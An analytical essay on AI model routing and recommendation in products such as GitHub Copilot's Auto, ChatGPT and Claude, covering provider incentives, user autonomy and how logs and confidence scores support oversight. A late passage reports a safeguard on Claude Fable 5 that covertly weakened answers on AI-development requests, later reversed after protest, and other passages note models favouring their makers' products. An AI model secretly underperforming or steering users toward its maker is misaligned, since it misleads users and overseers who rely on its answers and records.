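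GitHub also gave paying subscribers a discount for using Auto. Copilot counted each request against a monthly allowance, and more expensive models used up more of it. Auto took 10% off, so a model that normally used one request from the allowance used 0.9. A subscriber with 300 requests could make about 333 to such a model through Auto.

The discount applied even if Auto selected the model that the subscriber would have picked, so GitHub was in effect paying people to let it choose, presumably because it could then move their work to models that weren't busy. This was a fairly open way to influence the choice, since subscribers could see how much more it would cost to pick a model themselves and decide whether to pay it. The discount may still have persuaded some of them to accept a worse model for a hard task, because they were sure of the saving but couldn't easily see the loss of quality.

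Auto also left out every model that cost more than one request, so it could not choose a more expensive model even for a bug that justified one. Like the weight on cost in a router's formula, the list of models partly determined which model users got before anyone typed a prompt.

From May 2026, Auto did consider the task. According to GitHub's *Auto model selection now routes based on your task in VS Code*, it assessed how much reasoning the request needed, how complex the code was, how hard the bug would be to diagnose and which tools were needed. The discount and the price limit stayed. GitHub reported that the new version used fewer tokens in its own tests with no loss of quality, but gave no figures in the announcement. The claim needs an independent check, because most commercial routers in the test described earlier did worse than a weighted coin toss.

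Copilot usually keeps the same model for a whole session. Techzine reports that GitHub found switching models mid-session raised costs and hardly improved results. A bad first choice may affect hours of work, though a subscriber can correct it by selecting another model.

GitHub described its June 2026 change to Copilot's Free and Student plans as "removing the need for manual choice", but people on those plans can no longer choose a model at all. Auto chooses for them. Someone who thinks Auto has picked the wrong model for a bug can rewrite the request and hope for a different result, or pay for a better plan. Students also can't give two models of their choice the same task, which is an easy way to learn how models differ.

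GitHub had practical reasons to want control over demand. In April it had stopped selling several subscriptions, including Student, to keep the service stable, and it didn't start bringing them back until mid-June. If a free service doesn't have enough computing power, letting everyone pick the most popular model could slow it down for everyone. GitHub expected Auto to shorten waiting times and keep more people within their usage limits.

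At the same time, GitHub removed the "Preview" label from models made by Microsoft, its parent company. It explained that users no longer needed these labels to guide their decisions, because Auto was managing the choice. But even people who can't choose a model had a use for the label, because it gave them a reason to check an unfinished model's work more carefully. A student can still see which model wrote a piece of code, but not that Microsoft had considered the model a preview. Subscribers who still pick their own models lost the same information.

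OpenAI and GitHub restricted their free users in opposite ways. OpenAI took the router away from free ChatGPT users, while GitHub took the model menu away from free Copilot users. Paying customers kept more control on both services, and each company had a financial reason for its choice.

### When the provider and the user prefer different models

Mahmood's mathematical model shows when those financial reasons work against the user. It describes a game between a provider with two AI models, standard and reasoning, and a user who pays a flat subscription. The provider first decides which model to use and how often to move a failed task from the standard model to the reasoning model. The user sees this policy and decides whether to keep trying after a failure or give up.

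As before, p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, t is what the wait costs the user, and V is the value of a finished task. The provider's computing cost per attempt is c. A user who tries until the task is done needs 1 ÷ p attempts on average, so the provider pays c ÷ p per completed task and the user is left with V − t ÷ p. Suppose V is 1:

| | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
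| Chance of success, p | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| User's delay per attempt, t | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Provider's cost per attempt, c | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Average attempts needed | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Provider's cost per completed task | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| User's net value | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The provider prefers the standard model because it costs half as much per completed task, even after retries. The user prefers the reasoning model because waiting for it once, though slightly longer than a single wait for the standard model, is faster than waiting for the standard model three times. Because the provider chooses, the user gets the standard model.

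As in the example at the start, threatening to leave wouldn't help her, because even the standard model is worth her time (0.3 compared with 0.2 per attempt). Mahmood proves that when both models are worth her time, the provider can ignore the cost of losing her and choose the model with the lower cost per completed task.

The provider's and user's interests match if the model that costs the provider less per completed task also takes the user less time. In the example, this would happen if the reasoning model's cost fell below 0.15 per attempt, half its current level. Cheaper computing could therefore end this conflict without any change to the router.

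Charging extra for the reasoning model could also end it. The provider saves about 0.17 by using the standard model, while the user loses about 0.33. If the user paid an extra 0.25 for the reasoning model, both would be better off. This is a good argument for letting people buy stronger models or longer thinking, as ChatGPT's plans do, although it doesn't help those who can't afford them.

The user does worse when the task is worth less to her. Suppose V is 0.5. The time she spends on an attempt with the standard model (0.2) now outweighs the average benefit (0.15), so she gives up after one failure unless the provider is likely enough to switch her to the reasoning model. The provider's choice depends on how much it would lose if she gave up, for example because she might cancel her subscription. Applying Mahmood's formulas to these numbers gives a threshold of 0.25 for that loss. Below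 the threshold, the provider offers only the standard model and lets her give up, while above it, the provider switches her after about 23% of failures, just enough to make her stay. In both cases she ends up 0.05 worse off than if she had never asked, whereas she would have gained 0.17 if the provider had sent her straight to the reasoning model.

A cascade can therefore appear to offer the user a lot while giving her almost nothing. This result depends partly on the assumption that she always makes one attempt, however poor the offer. A real user who understood how poor the offer was would do the task another way.

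In the same game, both sides can also prefer the standard model. Suppose an easy question is worth 0.25, the standard model gets it right 95% of the time and the reasoning model 98%, and the delays are the same as before. A wait of 0.3 is too long for an answer worth so little, so the user wants the standard model, which is also much cheaper for the provider. This resembles WIRED's account of why people left when ChatGPT's router gave them slow answers. If most free users ask easy questions, making the fast model their default may have served them well, while making things worse for the minority with harder questions, such as those about a forty-page contract.

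### Slowing the service on purpose

Mahmood's most worrying result is that a provider can sometimes gain by making its models slower. On a flat subscription, every retry costs the provider money and brings in no extra revenue. If losing a frustrated user costs little, the provider may prefer that she give up rather than retry.

In the first example, suppose each task she abandons costs the provider 0.10 in expected future income. Normally she retries until the standard model succeeds, which costs the provider 0.17. If the provider lengthens the delay from 0.2 to just over 0.3, an attempt is no longer worth her time and she stops after one failure. The provider then spends 0.05 on the single attempt and has a 70% chance of losing 0.10, for an expected cost of 0.12. It saves about 0.05, while she loses the full benefit she had been getting from the service, about 0.33.

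The provider no longer gains from slowing the service once an abandoned task costs it more than the cheapest way of completing the task, which is 0.17 in this case. To reach that point or avoid the problem, Mahmood suggests that users can cancel more readily, providers can offer a guarantee, or users can opt out of routing and pick a model themselves. The last option supports the critics who want an override, but it would protect the owner less well than the user in the game because, unlike that user, she doesn't know how likely each model is to succeed.

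The proof shows that a company could profit from deliberately slowing its answers, but it doesn't show that any company does so. OpenAI's behaviour suggests the opposite, since it shortened thinking times and reportedly dropped the router for free users partly because slow answers were driving them away. It seems to have valued daily visits more than the computing it might have saved by discouraging people.

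Several other assumptions limit what the game can show about real products. The game has only one provider, so a user who gets 0.33 can't move to a rival that offers 0.67. With competition, a provider that gave her the worse model would risk losing her, but only if she could tell that the rival was better. The game also gives every attempt the same chance of success, whereas a real model that has misread a clause twice will probably misread it again. Real users seldom know the routing policy, and if they don't notice that they are getting a weaker model, a provider has even less reason to offer a better one.

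### What cheap routing pays for

A user on a flat subscription has a bad incentive of her own. Extra computing costs her nothing, so she has no reason to use the standard model whenever the reasoning model is even slightly better and she can wait. Platformer supports user control but accepts that some people surely use reasoning models when less would do. Its columnist also doubts that users have any reason to trust a company to choose for them, since platforms will push the cheapest option whenever they can. (He discloses that his partner works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.)

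When computing is limited, one person's extra reasoning leaves less for others. Suppose the provider in the first example has 100 units of computing. That is enough to complete 600 tasks with the standard model, each worth 0.33 to a user, or 300 with the reasoning model, each worth 0.67. The total value is about 200 either way, but the standard model spreads it over twice as many tasks, so users get less from each task and more people can be served. Slightly different numbers would favour one model or the other, but a company that gives free users a model that needs less computing isn't necessarily giving them less in total.

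Providers have limited computing capacity. When Altman announced higher limits on reasoning in August 2025, he warned of "capacity trade-offs", such as between existing users and new ones. A year later, OpenAI made Luna, the cheapest model of its generation, the default for free users and gave them unlimited text chats at about the same time. Earlier in 2026, free users could send only a limited number of messages every few hours. The cheaper model probably helped OpenAI afford the unlimited chats, though the company hasn't said so. The advertising it had begun to show on its Free and Go plans may have helped too.

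This is a good defence of limiting how much expensive computing people can use, but a weaker one of letting a router decide where they use it. A company can ration its reasoning model by giving each person a fixed number of requests, as ChatGPT does on its paid plans, or by having a router select the requests that seem to need it. An allowance lets the owner save her requests for the contract, because she knows what a missed penalty clause would cost. A router can detect that a contract is long and complicated, but not whether she is about to sign it or is only curious about the wording. Mahmood recommends that routers estimate each task's value to the user as well as the chance of success.

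Allowances also have a drawback, illustrated by Altman's figures, because people who don't know when a reasoning model would help will leave their requests unused. A provider can combine the two methods by having the router handle ordinary requests and letting each person choose the stronger model a certain number of times. ChatGPT's paid plans worked roughly this way in June 2026, when automatic switches didn't count towards the manual allowance.

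### Recommendations that favour the maker's own models

Besides wanting to save money, a provider might choose badly for its users because it wants them to use its own products. ChatGPT's router could choose only among OpenAI's models, so it could never recommend another company's model to the owner, even if that model would review her contract better. A "best for this task" label on such a service can only mean the best of the company's own models.

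Copilot offers models from several companies, including GitHub's owner, Microsoft, so its router could favour Microsoft's models without users realizing. GitHub hasn't published how often Auto selects each company's models, and nothing in its announcements shows such a preference. GitHub could easily release these figures, which would be more useful alongside each model's success rate, since a cheap and capable Microsoft model might often be a good choice.

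The preference could also come from a model itself. In DecisionBench, the test of delegation described earlier, some models favoured others from the same maker. But those models were handing parts of a task to other models, and a model could behave differently when advising a customer on which AI to buy, particularly if its developer had trained it to be even-handed about competitors.

Researchers could run a simple test of whether models favour their makers. They would ask models from several companies which AI should review a supply contract, give each the same table of prices and success rates, then swap the brand names in the table and ask again. A model that favoured its maker would keep recommending the same brand instead of following the figures. The owner could try a rough version herself by asking two rival assistants the same question, but if each recommended its own maker's model,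 she would still have to find out which was right.

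## Whether choosing one's AI is a choice worth protecting

Suppose a router had no reason to save its provider money and chose better than most users do. Some critics would still object, because they think people should decide which AI handles their work. Their argument has four steps:

1. People have a claim to direct the decisions that shape their work and thinking.
2. Which AI they use is one of those decisions, because models differ in character, in values and in how their makers treat data, as well as in skill.
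3. Recommendations and defaults weaken people's direction of that decision.
4. Tools should therefore neither recommend a model nor assign one by default.

### Goals and means

The claim to direct one's own decisions comes from liberal political theory. As Yeung (2017) summarises it in *'Hypernudge'*, a critique of software that steers people, a person's choices about her own affairs deserve respect because they are hers, even when they are foolish. But the theory doesn't entitle her to any particular set of options. Someone who takes the last seat at a bar doesn't wrong the next customer, who has to stand. On this view, a company that offers one model doesn't wrong a customer who wanted twenty, unless the choice of model is one of the few that affect a person's whole life.

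Choosing one's AI is usually not a choice worth protecting. The owner wants to avoid signing a contract that could ruin her, and the model is a means to that. She still directs her work when a tool picks the model, if she decides what to ask, what to believe and whether to sign.

Developers seem to draw a similar line. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) reports how much autonomy they would give an AI. Most accepted work the AI had produced but did not let it make the decisions, and in design work and work with people, most wanted suggestions only. These answers support the distinction only indirectly, because they concern what an AI may do rather than which AI does it.

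Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, distinguish autonomy within one field from autonomy in general. A programmer who loses some of his ability to write code alone may have lost nothing important if he writes better programs with an AI. They consider it much worse to lose control over one's decisions or values. Knowing which model to pick looks more like the programmer's skill than like that kind of control.

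Goals and means are harder to separate when the question is about values. If the owner asks whether to drop a supplier she has worked with for twenty years, one model's answer might emphasize loyalty and another's profit, and neither answer would be wrong. Whoever picks the model therefore has some influence over what she ends up wanting.

### One task or a lasting relationship

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, expect different models to affect users differently even when the requests are identical, because the models have distinct personalities, but their data cover only Claude. They would like standard comparisons of the values that models express, so that people could choose an assistant on that basis.

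Companies treat data differently, which is a good reason to let people set limits. If a menu includes models from several companies, the router's choice may determine which company receives the contract and under what terms. The owner could control this without choosing a model each time by excluding certain companies once and letting the router choose among the rest.

A model's character hardly matters for a single contract review, but it matters more if someone discusses her business with the same assistant every day for a year. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that as a user stops second-guessing a system that can only talk, the system gains the power to act. A safety check before release may show that no single answer can do much harm, but it would miss this growing influence.

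Choosing an AI for daily advice is more like hiring an adviser than picking a tool. It makes sense that some people were upset to lose GPT-4o even though its replacement was more capable. A router that often switched models might keep any one model from gaining much influence over the user, but the user could stop questioning the router instead.

### Delegating the choice

The best-known reply is that people can exercise autonomy by handing a choice to someone else. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1998 working paper, published in *Ethics* in 1999) describes strategies that people adopt in advance to avoid weighing every choice as it comes. Each strategy takes effort at a different time. The table applies four of them to choosing a model.

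| Strategy | Effort beforehand | Effort at the time | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | Low | Low | Takes the first model on the list |
| Small steps | Low | Low | Tries Model B on one short contract before relying on it |
| A rule | High | Low | Compares the models once, then always uses Model C for contracts |
| Delegation | Low | High, but someone else makes it | Leaves the choice to Auto or a colleague |

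She could also study every model before every request, which takes a lot of effort both in advance and when she chooses. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's example of this approach is Hamlet.

They suggest that rational people try to minimize the total cost of deciding and of making mistakes. Suppose the owner spends two minutes choosing a model, and that time is worth $2 to her. She picks the wrong model 10% of the time, and the router does so 15% of the time. For a routine email, where the wrong model costs her $5, choosing costs her $2.50 on average and delegating costs $0.75. For the contract, where the wrong model costs her $500, choosing costs $52 on average and delegating costs $75. Choosing and delegating cost the same when a mistake costs $40. Even someone who chooses better than the router should therefore delegate most of her requests and choose the model herself only for the important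 ones.

This calculation leaves out responsibility. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit acknowledge that people sometimes think they should take responsibility for a decision even if another method would give a better result. An owner might feel this way about whether to sign a contract, but probably not about which model checks it.

The owner also has to be the one who decides to delegate. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit note that paternalism can be seen as delegation without consent. An owner who learns what Auto does and turns it on has delegated the choice, but if Auto was already on and she never noticed, the provider chose for her. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) likewise recommends that any delegation of decisions to an AI be explicit and intended, and in general not secret. So this reply rules out a ban on automatic assignment, but it doesn't justify a default that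 people don't know about.

Making everyone choose a model would not solve the problem. In *Second-Order Agency* (2024), Sunstein points out that many people want to decide when to decide, and may find some choices a burden. A tool could instead ask each new user once whether it should choose models for her. Answering would take a few seconds, and a user who said yes would have actually delegated the choice.

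Feeling more autonomous also does not always mean performing better. *Give Me a Choice* (2024) cites an experiment in which people whose AI support was always available felt less autonomous but performed better than people who could choose when to see it. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the AI was mostly right and the people who could choose used it less.

Another study it cites involved loan officers whose main job was to enter data into an AI system and pass on its decisions. They began to manipulate the data to regain some control over the outcome. If people lose a choice, they may therefore look for a way around the system, which could be worse than letting them override it.

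### A menu of unexplained names

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit distinguish choosing, which means deciding for reasons, from picking, which means deciding without them. An owner who faces a list of unfamiliar model names can only pick. Removing the list would take away an option, but not a decision she was making for her own reasons. They also point out that having a thousand television channels can make deciding harder without improving what anyone watches.

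Buijsman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their account of autonomy, which requires competence as well as values that are one's own. A competent user knows when to rely on a tool and when to question it. A damaged shovel looks damaged, and radiologists learn to recognise when a patient's breathing has spoiled a scan. AI failures usually have no such signs, so users can't easily detect them, and choosing from a list of AI names doesn't help.

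But people can learn what the names mean by using the models. If the owner used Model B for a year, she might notice that it often missed links between distant clauses, and start checking those herself. If Auto switched among three models without showing their names, she couldn't tell which model made the mistakes. This is a good argument for keeping the menu for people who use it, and for always showing which model ran. It doesn't show that newcomers should have to start with a bare list.

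### Choice engines

Critics who want a neutral menu can't have one, because some model has to come first in the list, and people are more likely to notice it. Sunstein argues that objecting to steering in general is pointless, because every way of presenting options steers people somehow. It makes more sense to object to particular kinds of steering.

Sunstein has since proposed choice engines, AI systems that help consumers choose. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), he observes that many people lack information or have biases that lead them to harm their future selves. He calls these harms internalities. For example, the owner might use a fast model to save a minute today and pay for a missed penalty clause next year. A choice engine could warn her about the clause and still let her use the fast model. Because people care about different things, Sunstein wants the engines to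 give personalised advice and leave people largely free to choose. In *Liberal AI* (2026), he argues that they can preserve people's autonomy and respect their dignity while correcting for bias and ignorance.

Sunstein also warns that self-interested companies could use choice engines to exploit the same ignorance and biases. In his chapter in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he adds that the engines may have biases of their own. Both warnings apply to model recommendations, since providers and their models may favour the maker's products. Sunstein has in mind engines that the law authorises or requires, which could come with rules against such conduct. His case therefore supports an independent recommender, or one that the owner's firm controls, better than it supports a provider's own "recommended" label.

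Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* objects instead that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. It argues that liberals such as John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek defended freedom of choice because the chooser knows best, and that this reason no longer holds if an AI knows better.

This is a serious problem for anyone who defends the model menu by saying that users know their own needs. The owner knows what a missed clause would cost her, but she could tell the router that. If the router then chose better than she could, a defender of the menu would need another reason for letting her choose. Two possible reasons are that she has to live with the result and that making such judgements is part of running her own business. Both seem to be stronger reasons for letting her decide whether to sign the contract than for letting her decide which model reads it.

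### Steering that is personal and hard to see

Yeung replies to Sunstein that the kind of steering matters, even if some steering is unavoidable. A nudge, as Richard Thaler and Sunstein define it, predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing people's economic incentives. A "recommended" label is a nudge, but an Auto-only plan is not, because it leaves nothing to choose. Yeung treats such automated decisions separately.

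Yeung contrasts a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump is the same for everyone, so it also slows ambulances. Google Maps suggests a route to each driver, and if the driver ignores it, the software immediately suggests another from the new position. She calls this kind of steering a "hypernudge". It changes with the person's behaviour and with trends across all users, and it sends data back to the company, which can use the data for other purposes. One company can steer millions of people this way at the same time, and none of them can see what the others are shown.

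By this standard, a label that recommends Model B to everyone is like a speed hump. It would be a hypernudge if the tool learned that the owner usually accepts suggestions described as "faster", then used that word for whichever model its provider wanted to promote. She could still pick another model, but she would have no way to notice the pattern, whereas anyone can see that a list is in alphabetical order.

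A notice in the terms of service would not fix this. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every online privacy policy one meets would take 244 hours a year. She also argues that consenting to the use of one's data is different from consenting to deception. Valid consent would have to cover the specific method of steering. The owner would learn almost nothing from "we recommend models in ways that support our business", and much more from "when two models are nearly equal, we recommend the one that costs us less". If the owner kept using the tool after reading the second notice, she would have agreed to something definite, although Yeung doubts that many people would read even that one.

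Her cafeteria example suggests a test for recommendations. A manager who puts healthy food in front could post a sign explaining why, but the sign might make the arrangement less effective. A recommendation based on better expected results should still work when it is explained, because the explanation gives people a reason to follow it. If people stop following a recommendation once they know how it works, it probably depended on their ignorance.

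Yeung wrote about search engines and news feeds before people used chatbots, and the router in ChatGPT's 2025 version chose the model for users instead of steering them towards one. Her argument is therefore a warning about what personalised model recommendations could become. It supports a ban on hidden steering, but the critics want a ban on all recommendations.

### Many small delegations

Critics worry that a person who lets software choose the model, then the wording, then the decision will eventually direct very little, even if each delegation is harmless. The largest relevant study, by Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, covered 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

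They call a person disempowered if her beliefs become less accurate, her value judgements stop being her own, or her actions no longer fit her values. A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so they mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. Anthropic gives the approximate rates:

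| What the conversation could do | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distort beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Replace the user's value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Replace the user's own decisions and actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In a mild case, a user might ask whether to send a message now, while in a severe one the user hands over many decisions in several areas of life. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software. Work like the discount bug therefore carries little of this risk compared with questions about how to live.

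Signs of actual harm were rarer. About 1 conversation in 2,100 suggested that a user had adopted a false belief, and about 1 in 5,600 that a user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, because many people would never return to report their regret.

Users mostly asked for these scripts and verdicts and usually accepted them, and Anthropic describes them as giving up their judgement voluntarily. Not every such conversation is harmful. Sharma and colleagues say that neither deferring to someone nor losing a skill is disempowering in itself. For example, a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered in their sense.

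The user ratings are more troubling. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, users approved of those with moderate or severe potential more often than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs. But people who had apparently adopted false beliefs still approved more often than average, perhaps because they hadn't realised the beliefs were false.

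These ratings are a problem for both sides of the dispute about routers. A router that learned from users' approval might send people to the model that flatters them most, but people choosing from a menu might also pick that model because it flatters them. Letting them choose would respect their decision but wouldn't protect their judgement from flattery.

The risk from training on approval may be smaller than the ratings suggest. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers by how much people would like them, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Selecting answers by its scores barely changed the share of disempowering ones, so it also offered little protection against them.

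Sharma and colleagues argue that small delegations add up, but their study doesn't show this because they looked at each conversation separately and couldn't follow anyone over time. Disempowerment potential increased in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. The study also didn't compare people who chose their model with people whose software chose it for them.

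*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on the other side. Its 51 participants, daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, consistently said that long-term use had given them more control over their lives. The research team is partly from Google, which sells such a chatbot. The study also relies on how users feel, and Sharma and colleagues' ratings suggest that people can feel good about conversations that weaken their judgement. Still, people who use a tool every day may know things about its benefits that transcripts don't show.

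### Taking the choice back

A delegation is much safer if the person can end it. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit suggest that a delegate who knows this may behave better as a result. They also mention a milder form of control, in which the delegate only advises. For the owner, that would mean replacing Auto with a recommendation when a contract is important.

But the right to take a choice back is of little use to someone who can no longer make it. Buijsman and colleagues cite studies in which doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses after relying on AI, and auditors who had mostly worked with support software did worse at audit tasks. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that designers should help people return to deciding for themselves, for instance through regular practice without the AI. *When History Overrides Intent*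 (2026) argues that, with agents, a person who has the final say over what an AI produces doesn't necessarily control the action it leads to.

The owner needs to stay able to read a contract, but she doesn't need regular practice at picking models, since she can relearn that from a good comparison table. To let her reverse the choice of model in practice, the tool could record which model did each review and let her rerun an old contract on another one before she switches. It should also tell her when Auto starts using a new model.

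Handing over the choice of model can be hard to undo, even with good records. On an Auto-only plan, she can take the choice back only by paying more or leaving. Leaving is easy if she uses the tool for single contracts and keeps her own files. It is much harder if the assistant holds two years of conversations about her business that she can't move to another company. In that case, the provider should get her agreement before changing the model and give her time to try the new one while the old one is still available.

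## What recommendations and scores give to oversight

The records that would let the owner take back the choice of model could also let her, an auditor or a regulator check how well the tool and her staff have been choosing. How much they can find out depends on what the tool saves.

### What a record makes possible

Suppose the contract tool saves an entry like this for every recommendation:

| What the tool saves | Entry for one contract |
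|---|---|
| Recommendation | Model B |
| Predicted success | 84% |
| Options passed over | Model A at 90%, Model C at 60% |
| Value placed on a correct review | $1 |
| Person's decision | Accepted after 4 seconds |
| Outcome | Missed a penalty clause |

The entry lets the owner look for the cause of the failed review. If the tool had picked Model B silently and saved nothing, she would know only that the review had failed. The value of $1 was far too low for this contract and made the tool rank Model B above Model A, so whoever chose it made a mistake. The employee accepted too quickly to have compared the options. The prediction may have been fine, since a model rated at 84% will sometimes fail. She would need many entries to tell whether the tool's predictions are too high.

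This is a good argument for keeping records, but a weaker one for recommendations. A tool that assigns models automatically can record everything in the table except the person's decision, and an unrecorded recommendation is as hard to audit as a choice the tool makes without telling anyone.

The person's decision is useful because it lets an overseer measure the override rate, the share of recommendations that people replace with their own choice. This rate is easy to calculate and easy to misread. Suppose two firms each get 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong:

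| | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 40 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 10 of 950 | 47 of 950 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |

Staff at the first firm catch most of the tool's mistakes. Staff at the second override right and wrong recommendations at almost the same rate, so their approval adds very little. An auditor who saw only the 5% figure could not tell the two firms apart.

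To fill in such a table, a firm has to know how the rejected recommendations would have turned out, so it would have to run the rejected model on a sample of these cases and pay a lawyer to mark the results.

Recording overrides may also discourage them, because employees named in the log have more reason to fear blame for rejecting a recommendation.

### Using scores to decide what to check

Few firms have time to check everything. Suppose the tool makes 1,000 assignments in a month, and in 50 of them the chosen model makes a serious error. Staff can review 100 pieces of work. If they pick these at random, they will find about five of the 50 errors. If they review the 100 with the lowest confidence scores, and those contain 40% of the errors, they will find 20. At half an hour per review, each error takes an average of 2.5 hours to find instead of 10.

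The scores don't have to be very good for this to work. If they carried no information outside the lowest tenth, the example would need an AUROC of only about 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. In the tests described earlier, agents' final scores were above that level for web searches but below it for finished code. With the same pattern of scores and an AUROC of 0.55, the lowest tenth would contain about ten errors, still twice as many as a random sample.

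Calibration makes no difference here because only the order of the scores determines what staff review. It matters if the firm also considers what an error would cost. A contract with a 10% chance of a $10,000 mistake has an expected loss of $1,000, while a routine email with a 40% chance of a $5 mistake has an expected loss of $2. Staff should check the contract first even though its confidence score is higher, but they can only make this comparison if the percentages are roughly accurate.

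The weakness of this method is that staff never review errors with high confidence scores. In the example, 30 errors lie outside the lowest tenth. Suppose ten of them have the same cause, a new kind of penalty clause that Model B always misreads and always scores at 95%. Staff who review only low scores will never see this kind of error, and their results will look good because they will keep finding about 20 other errors a month.

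Some checks therefore have to be random. The table shows what happens as staff move some of their 100 reviews from the lowest scores to a random sample of the rest, assuming errors are spread evenly within the lowest tenth.

| Lowest-scored reviews | Random reviews | Errors found | Chance of seeing any of the ten confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| 80 | 20 | about 17 | 20% |
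| 50 | 50 | about 12 | 42% |
| 0 | 100 | 5 | 65% |

With 20 random checks, staff catch about three fewer errors a month. If the problem with the new clause continues, they have about a 93% chance of seeing at least one example within a year, though they still have to recognise it as part of a pattern.

The random checks also measure how often work outside the low-scored group is wrong. In the example, the true rate is about 3.7%. After a year of 20 checks a month, the firm could estimate that rate to within about 2.4 percentage points. Without random checks, it would have no estimate. A seller could then make its tool look more reliable just by raising the scores so that fewer fell below a firm's cut-off for review.

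Reviewers should not know which cases came from the random sample. If they did, they might read those less carefully, much as people in the advice experiments relaxed when a suggestion looked reliable.

### Whether people can see that the model changed

These checks also depend on knowing which model did the work. Products disclose this in different ways:

| Product | What happens | How the user can find out |
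|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Auto picks a model | The model's name appears on hovering over a chat response, in the terminal, or at the end of a cloud agent's response |
| ChatGPT (October 2025) | The router moves a sensitive conversation to another model | ChatGPT names the active model if the user asks |
| Codex (early 2026) | A safety check moves a request to an older model | A notice appears, at first only in a test version of one tool, and API logs name the model |
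| Claude | A safeguard moves a request to a less capable model | A notice appears, and a label on the response names the model |

A Copilot user who selects Auto already knows that the software is choosing the model, so making the model's name easy to look up may be enough. The name can still matter because, according to GitHub, Auto may give people on individual plans a model that is still under evaluation unless they turn this off.

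Disclosure matters more when a user picks one model and gets another. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's router had been sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to reasoning models. OpenAI said GPT-5 Instant had become equally good at handling these parts, and the router would now send them there even if the user had selected a different non-reasoning model. ChatGPT would still name the active model when asked.

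That helps only people who already suspect a switch. Discretion may be justified, since a notice about software could be jarring to someone in distress. But a small label on the response would not interrupt the conversation, and the person could find it later.

OpenAI was more open about switching models in Codex, its programming tool. Its *Cyber Safety* page for developers explains that automated checks could move some requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2. When OpenAI wrote the page, only an early test version of the command-line tool displayed a notice, but OpenAI promised notices in the other versions within days. Until then, some developers could have been working with the older model without being told. OpenAI invited users to report mistaken switches, but they could do so only if they noticed them.

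According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Claude's apps show a notice when the model switches and label the response with the name of the model that wrote it. The model menu then stays on the less capable model until the user changes it. Users can also have the conversation pause instead of switching, so that they can decide what to do next. This is the most informative of the four designs because the user doesn't have to ask, hover or read a log.

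Anthropic had not originally planned to disclose every such intervention. It released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page safety document called a system card. One paragraph described a safeguard for requests about developing cutting-edge AI models. Fable would answer these requests less effectively, and the limit was "not visible to the user", as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers protested within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage".

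Anthropic apologised and changed the safeguard. The revised Anthropic *System Card* (2026) records the change in an entry dated June 11. Affected requests now go to an Opus model, and Anthropic's apps show the user which model received the request. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to take over. Some other Claude interfaces log every switch, so an overseer could count them.

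Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation to developers. The company said it had wanted to release Fable 5 quickly. A visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it has to be more robust, while an invisible one could be narrower and cause few false alarms. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said users should be able to see what safeguards it has in place, and why. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restriction altogether.

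The original design shows why a model's name can be too little information. Fable 5 would have written the weakened answers itself, so a label naming it would have been accurate but still misleading. A researcher comparing models would have recorded a failure by Fable 5 and concluded that it was bad at the task. Three requests in 10,000 would hardly affect an average across all users, but they could have spoiled the records of someone who worked mainly in the affected field. The system card disclosed the safeguard, but users could not tell which answers it had changed, and an audit depends on knowing that.

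Visible safeguards also have a drawback. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the new version, and each one sends a harmless request to a weaker model. But users can see these mistakes and complain about them. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update cut the number of switches on biology questions by about 85% in the company's own tests. Because Claude announces each switch, people who ask such questions can compare that figure with their own experience.

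### Who takes the blame

A log that records which model was used can also record who clicked "accept". Critics worry that this person's approval becomes a formality and that they take the blame when something goes wrong. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the person nearest the controls can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the company behind it.

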